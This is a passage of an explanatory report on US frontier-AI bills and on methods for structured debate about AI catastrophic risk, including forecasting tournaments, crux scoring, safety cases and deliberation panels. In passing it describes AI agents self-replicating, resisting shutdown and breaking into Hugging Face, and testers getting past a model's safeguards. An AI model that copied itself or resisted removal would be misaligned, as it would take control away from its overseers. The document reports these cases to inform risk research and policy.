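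| Arrangement | Who has to convince whom | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Present voluntary process | Nobody, though developers can let the government see a model first | The developer can release the model |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers have to satisfy licensed reviewers that they have dealt with catastrophic risk | The developer may have to improve its plans, but the government seems to have few ways to act early |
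| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department has to convince a judge that severe harm is imminent | The model stays available |
| Amodei's November outline | Developers have to pass independent tests and meet safety thresholds | Probably delay, depending on how the law words the thresholds |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Developers have to convince a new department, and can't do so for superintelligence | The developer can't deploy the system |

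A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require certain developers to be able to shut their systems down (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). That rule needs much less agreement about the danger than a ban does, because keeping an off switch is probably a small burden by comparison.

Federal proposals also have to be compared with state law. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) cites the office of one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors as saying that the act would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. For a Californian, the alternative to a weak federal law may therefore be a stronger state law that already exists, and the federal law should then be compared with that state law rather than with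 having no law.

In September the FRONTIER Act's sponsor hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December. But *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported at the end of November that legislation had largely stalled. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but the shape of their AI legislation is still unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump could still veto a bill, so it may need support from people who disagree about how dangerous AI is.

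## Ways of making opposing arguments answer each other

Most people in this dispute can choose which of their opponents' arguments to answer. Jensen Huang can tell an interviewer there is no chance of the world ending by 2030, Dario Amodei can publish an essay about swarms of agents, and neither has to reply to the other. Several groups have tried to change this by bringing opponents together under agreed rules. People who spend weeks listening to each other mostly keep their opinions, but they learn more about where they disagree.

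### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. The specialists included published AI researchers from leading laboratories and people who study extinction risks at think tanks. Rewards for accuracy have little effect on forecasts about 2100, because nobody can check them for decades, so the institute also gave participants an incentive to share arguments that others would find persuasive.

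Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that after four months, AI experts and superforecasters had not persuaded each other much. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. The groups were often closer on short-term questions. The experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

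Readers of the results suspected that the tournament hadn't been a fair test of argument. One participant wrote that his team's discussions had tailed off. Another did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Scott Alexander thought many participants might never have heard the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions.

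### Eight weeks of argument between 22 people

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller group and more support. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two specialists) who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the team expected them to put the risk above 10%. The team began looking for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

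The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. A virus that killed half of humanity wouldn't count, so the project bears only indirectly on most of the security dispute.

Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes, and moderators sat in on about 35 of the calls. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the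 median concerned participant.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the concerned group. Even the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the debate. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like it came from the discussions, which was how often other species had died out after humans arose.

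The project had no comparison group of people who made forecasts eight weeks apart without talking to each other, so we can't tell how much the forecasts would have changed without the discussions. The team also chose participants because they disagreed strongly and could defend their views. Someone who has never thought about the question might be much easier to persuade.

### How to score a crux

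Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The team turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and gave four questions about an hour each. Nearly all were about events by 2030. For each one, a participant estimated how likely the event was and how high the risk would be if it happened. The researchers then worked out the risk if it didn't happen, because the three numbers have to fit together:

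risk now = chance of crux × risk if true + (1 − chance of crux) × risk if false

In an invented example, the crux is whether an AI agent will copy itself to outside computers and resist removal for a month.

| | Sceptic | Worried expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the crux proves true | 10% | 50% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.95% | 25% | 24 points |
| Risk if the crux proves true | 5% | 35% | 30 points |
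| Risk if it proves false | 0.5% | 15% | 14.5 points |

If the agent does this, both people become more worried, but they also disagree more. Evidence can therefore widen a disagreement even when both sides accept it and agree which conclusion it supports. If the agent doesn't do this, the gap shrinks by about 10 points, almost entirely because the expert becomes less worried.

To judge whether the crux is worth investigating, we need the expected gap after it is settled. Calculating that takes a single probability, but the two people disagree, so Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of their odds. Here the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, so the mean is 1 to 3, or 25%. The expected gap is then 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 14.5, or 18.4 points, so settling this crux would close nearly a quarter of the disagreement on average.

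The result depends on measuring the gap in percentage points. The expert's estimate of the risk starts out 26 times as high as the sceptic's. In relative terms, the two move much closer if the crux proves true, when the ratio falls to seven, and slightly apart if it proves false, when the ratio rises to 30. Percentage points matter more for calculating an expected loss, but ratios better show that the sceptic has changed her mind a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic score because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

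### The cruxes they found

The question whose answer would bring most pairs of opponents closer together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR is the evaluation group that later investigated the Hugging Face incident.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with a typical pair, given the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found these abilities, the gap would rise to 30.33 points, and if it didn't, the gap would fall to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate an expected gap of 21.48 points, so the best crux anyone found would close about 5% of the disagreement. A plain average of the two gaps, weighted by the pair's combined probability of 22% that METR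 would find the abilities, is 21.67 points, a reduction of a little under 5%, so the effect is small either way. The difference between the two calculations seems to come from the logarithmic score.

The Hugging Face incident doesn't settle this question, because nobody has announced that the agents could do all three things the question requires. Asking the same 22 people for new forecasts would still be worthwhile, since many of the sceptics had said they wanted demonstrations rather than theories.

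The questions that mattered most to each group were almost entirely different. Concerned participants cared about progress in making AI behave as intended, and about war between major powers. Sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everyone, or whether an AI would seek power or swing an election. Answering the concerned group's questions may therefore do nothing to persuade the sceptics.

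Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned, it was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates. Looking to peers may be sensible, because a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something. But if everyone waits for everyone else, the group can be slow to react to new evidence.

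Some common topics of debate were useless as cruxes. The median member of each group wouldn't change their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4% a year to 2030, if the government required tests before release, or if AI risk became a partisan issue.

### Why they stayed apart

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they didn't understand each other. In a final survey, each side could list the other's best arguments fairly well. However, a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out the argument that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

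The omission may matter, although the report quotes only one person making the argument. The sceptics themselves argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Each side treated the outcome it didn't expect as a long chain of steps, and multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives a small number. Two equally careful people can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they break different outcomes into steps.

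Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much either. Any one crux accounted for only about 5 to 10% of the gap, though nobody asked how participants would react if several surprising things happened together. A single crux explains so little partly because a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising her estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that better cruxes may exist, and that 2030 may be too early to learn much about 2100.

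The groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of severe harm from AI within a thousand years, and the median sceptic 30%. Severe harm here includes outcomes well short of extinction, such as the loss of half the population. But for someone drafting a law, most of the disagreement is about timing, because the concerned group expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450.

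The last explanation is that the groups had different views of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which wiped out large mammals on most continents. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter said that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory, because they can't rely on precedent. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with a good forecasting record is strong evidence against the concerned group's argument. It is some evidence, but superforecasters earned their record mostly on questions about the next year or two, and their forecast for the mathematics medal was ten years too late.

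### What happens in other fields

Scientists who disagree have used adversarial collaboration for decades, usually to design an experiment for which their theories predict different results. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% said that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. None said the results had favoured their opponent's theory over their own.

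Even so, 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them with reservations. Most thought the work was better than their other research, and few reported serious conflict. They advised choosing opponents who are willing to learn, appointing a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust, and putting everything in writing beforehand, including a promise to publish whatever the result. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which.

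These results probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers contacted 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a project replied. Philip Tetlock also co-wrote the report on the 2023 AI project, so he is not a neutral judge of the method.

*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which came out of a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that opponents may compromise on a test that isn't closely related to either theory. In the AI dispute, a sceptic and a worried expert might agree to measure how well models answer virology questions because both accept the test, even though their real disagreement is about laboratory work. Before any test starts, each side should therefore say how much each possible result would change its view. If no result would change their views much, they have chosen the wrong test.

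### A joint statement

Opponents can also write down what they agree on. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who wrote *AI 2027*, expected AI to transform the world within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expected gradual change. In November 2025, they set out their shared views in Asterisk, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised when they couldn't find any. Nicholas Carlini, who later co-wrote Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, drafted the statement, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied.

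Much of it depends on the term "strong AGI", which they use for systems that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology that spreads gradually and works mainly as a tool | How long this period will last |
| Strong AGI within ten years | It would not be a normal technology | Whether it is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need slow feedback from the real world. |
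| Test scores | AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How much this shows about real work |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Whether such faults will last much longer than ten years |
| Overall importance | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Making AI behave as intended | Nobody has solved this, so people should treat every system as possibly unsafe | Whether other controls would work on much stronger systems |
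| Critical systems | Today's AI must not control them | Whether people could safely hand over such control later |
| Rapid progress in secret | It would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it | Whether AI that improves itself would cause an explosion in ability |
| Disclosure, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, government expertise, and wider use of AI in the economy | All are beneficial | Nothing that the statement mentions |

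This is useful to a legislator because it shows that some measures don't have to wait until the argument about superintelligence is settled. It is less useful for finding out who is right, because if both sides predict much the same next few years, what happens in those years can't provide much evidence for one side over the other. The authors say they are still working on measurements that could.

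Agreement doesn't make a claim true, either. According to the statement, AI won't be able to work on its own for long periods before strong AGI. Eight months later, agents worked for days inside unfamiliar systems and broke into Hugging Face. Either that claim needs revising or "long periods" meant something longer.

That ambiguity is also a sign that a joint statement is failing. Opponents can sign almost any statement that relies on words like "possible" and "beneficial". A chair can test each sentence by asking each side separately for a number or an example. The two sides haven't agreed on "outside audits" if one takes the term to mean that inspectors can stop a release and the other takes it to mean an annual report.

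### Double crux, argument maps and safety cases

Double crux is a method for two people who disagree. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit, taught it in its workshops. Each person lists claims that would change their mind about the main question if the claims turned out to be false. They compare lists until they find a claim on both that one believes and the other doesn't. Then they discuss only that claim, and repeat the process if they get stuck.

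Suppose a pessimist and an optimist disagree about whether AI will lead to more attacks on hospitals. The pessimist would worry less if the models criminals can use stayed years behind the best ones, and the optimist would worry more if the gap were only months. They can then look at how quickly free models have caught up in the past instead of arguing about hospitals.

The method works best when two people are curious and have no audience. If someone gives up a supposed crux and their opinion doesn't change, the method is failing, because their real reason lies elsewhere. It may also find no crux, as the 2023 project suggests, because the two groups' most important questions hardly overlapped. A claim can also be a partial crux. Narayanan and Kapoor say self-improving AI wouldn't lead to superintelligence, but the joint statement quotes them as admitting that their thesis is more likely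 to be wrong if such AI arrives.

An argument map suits larger groups and longer disputes. It is a diagram with the conclusion at the top and the premises below it. Lines join premises that support the conclusion only in combination, as all seven do in the hospital warning. An objection to a premise goes next to that premise, and each reply goes under its objection. A newcomer can then see which objections nobody has answered.

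Maps also help expose evidence that people have counted twice. Cal Newport cited the same experiment on Mythos Preview through two different people, which made it look like two findings. A map would show it as one box with two names beside it. But maps can keep growing indefinitely, because adding a box is easier than settling the claim in it. If a group has added 50 boxes in a month and nobody has changed their confidence in any premise, it should stop adding boxes and collect some data. Another bad sign is a cluster of objections attached to the conclusion itself, since these usually amount to "I don't believe it" and give the other side nothing to answer.

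A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must argue in writing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long required safety cases. A company that wants to release a hacking model might claim that no novice could use it to disable a hospital. It would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the safeguards stop malicious requests and that staff would notice anyone who got past them, and give evidence for each. Outside reviewers would add dated objections to the same document, the company would reply there, and each reviewer would note whether the reply was good enough.

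Such a record could have helped with the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Britain's AI Security Institute got past the model's safeguards and then couldn't verify how well OpenAI's fixes worked. A safety case would have listed that objection as unresolved on the day of release, and whoever approved the release would have had to sign a document that included it.

Safety cases fail when the people writing them assume the conclusion. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that those responsible for its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Two warning signs of this are a company that marks objections as resolved without new evidence and a reviewer who has never seen a safety case rejected.

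### Help from AI

AI could do some of the tedious work in these formats, such as summarising long exchanges or suggesting tests. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes a psychology project in which rival scientists had this kind of help. Their dispute is a good place to try the idea because it has nothing to do with AI risk, so an AI company has no obvious stake in the result.

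AI can also question people before they meet. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared an interactive AI guide with a fixed reflection exercise. In one pair of examples, both participants strongly opposed live facial recognition because people can't opt out of it. The AI guide prompted one of them to weigh that concern against the benefits of identifying suspects. A panel on frontier AI could use a guide like this to ask a worried participant about the patients a delay might harm, and a sceptic about what would happen if she were wrong.

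A third use of AI is to run the discussion. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which participants rated discussions with an AI mediator about as highly as those with a human one, but says that research on this is still limited. People can enjoy a discussion and leave it with false beliefs, so a better test is whether their beliefs become more accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) tests this. It recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and climate change, and compared a debate between AI systems with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer only half the time.

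In the AI dispute, unlike most others, the companies whose claims are in question also make the best assistants. A panel that asks Claude to summarise the case against Anthropic may get a fair summary, but critics will have reason to doubt it. Using models from two rival companies would help a little. It would help more if nobody could use a summary until the people whose views it describes had approved it. An AI-assisted panel is going wrong when its members argue with a model's version of their opponents' views even though the opponents are present and could answer for themselves.

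### One evening at Harvard

Most people are more likely to attend a talk than to join a collaboration that lasts for weeks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares spent about 13 minutes presenting the argument from his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

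They chose from seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%. The less people said they had known about the subject, the more they tended to move:

| Earlier knowledge | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
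| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The figures for experts come from two people out of ten, so the apparent fall could easily be chance. The evidence for the overall pattern is stronger. Newcomers may have moved most because they were hearing good arguments that the experts already knew, or because they are less able to spot what a speaker leaves out. The survey can't separate these explanations.

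The study also asked people only after the event how much they had known beforehand, so someone whose opinion had just changed might have been more inclined to answer "a little". The audience had chosen to come and was already far more worried than most AI researchers. There was no comparison group. The study's two authors, who were the speaker and the moderator, acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates after the talk.

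Those who had known only a little also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between changed estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. But an hour with one persuasive speaker could have the same effect whether he was right or wrong. Repeating the evening with a sceptical speaker would be a good check. If newcomers' estimates then fell by 12 points, that would show that the results depend on who is speaking.

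A deliberative poll has better protection against this. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, the organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced reading, let them talk in small groups and question competing experts, then poll them again. Participants often change their minds and measurably improve their knowledge of the facts. The obvious sign of trouble is an expert who says the reading material misrepresents their side.

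### A panel on one security claim

A government department, a newspaper or a university could combine the best parts of these formats. The procedure below is for a panel of three worried experts, three sceptics and a neutral chair, and uses a claim based on the hospital warning.

1. Agree on the wording. The claim might be: "By 31 December 2028, a court in one of ten named countries will have found that a person with no earlier break-ins used a frontier model to disable a hospital network for at least a day."
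2. Test the wording on awkward cases. Does it count if the hospital switched off its own network as a precaution, or if the attacker bought a stolen password? Each member answers alone, and if the answers differ, the panel rewrites the claim.
3. Have each side write the other's case, and don't go on until the other side accepts it.
4. Collect probabilities in private, each with a short note on how good the evidence is.
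5. List possible cruxes and score them as in the table above. Keep three or four that would move somebody and that the panel can check before anyone has to make a decision.
6. Choose the tests and who will run them, and agree in writing to publish the results whatever they are.
7. Ask each side for a dated list of what it would count as evidence against itself.
8. Meet again on those dates and publish the old and new probabilities side by side.

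The second step prevents a lot of wasted effort. In the 2023 project, both groups thought it important whether AI systems would tend to seek resources and resist shutdown. But when the question was whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate this, the answer had no value to the median member of either group. One participant asked who would judge what counted as a demonstration, and called his own forecast "essentially meaningless". On LessWrong, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post found that one criterion for another question could be far harder to meet than the others. The report gives even the METR question two deadlines, "before 2030" in some places and the end of 2030 in the full wording.

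The claim about hospitals leaves out whether the attacker would have failed without the model, because a court is unlikely to decide that. To test that, the panel needs a trial in which one group of novices uses the model and another uses older tools, with enough people to detect a doubling in the success rate. Courts are also slow, so an attack late in 2028 would probably not count. The panel can accept that or choose a quicker judge, such as a named security agency.

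Suppose the worried side starts at 40% and the sceptical side at 5%. Their lists might look like this:

| Date | Result | Counts against | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | In the trial, novices with the model do no better than those with older tools | Worried side | 40% to 20% |
| 30 June 2027 | Novices with the model succeed at least three times as often | Sceptical side | 5% to 15% |
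| 31 December 2027 | Inspectors find that nine in ten hospitals install urgent updates within a week | Worried side | 40% to 25% |
| 31 December 2027 | Police charge a first-time attacker who used a model against any hospital | Sceptical side | 5% to 25% |

Each change is relative to the starting figure, and the panel would have to agree separately on what to do if two of these things happened.

The chair should check that each side's numbers are consistent. Suppose the sceptics' current estimate is 5%, and they give a 20% chance to the second result, which would raise it to 15%. The other results must then lower it to 2.5% on average, because 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5. A side that says one result would make it more worried, but that the others wouldn't make it any less worried, hasn't thought through what the trial can show.

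The chair should also reject entries, even honest ones, that commit a side to little because they will almost certainly never be used. For example, in 2023 the median sceptic would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but put the chance of that happening at about 0.2%. Each side should include at least one result that it gives a 10% chance or more.

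If a date passes and the result goes against one side, its members may still refuse to change their minds. They might have a good reason, such as a fault in the trial that nobody foresaw. The panel should publish their reason next to the original promise, so that readers can judge whether anyone would have thought of it if the result had gone the other way.
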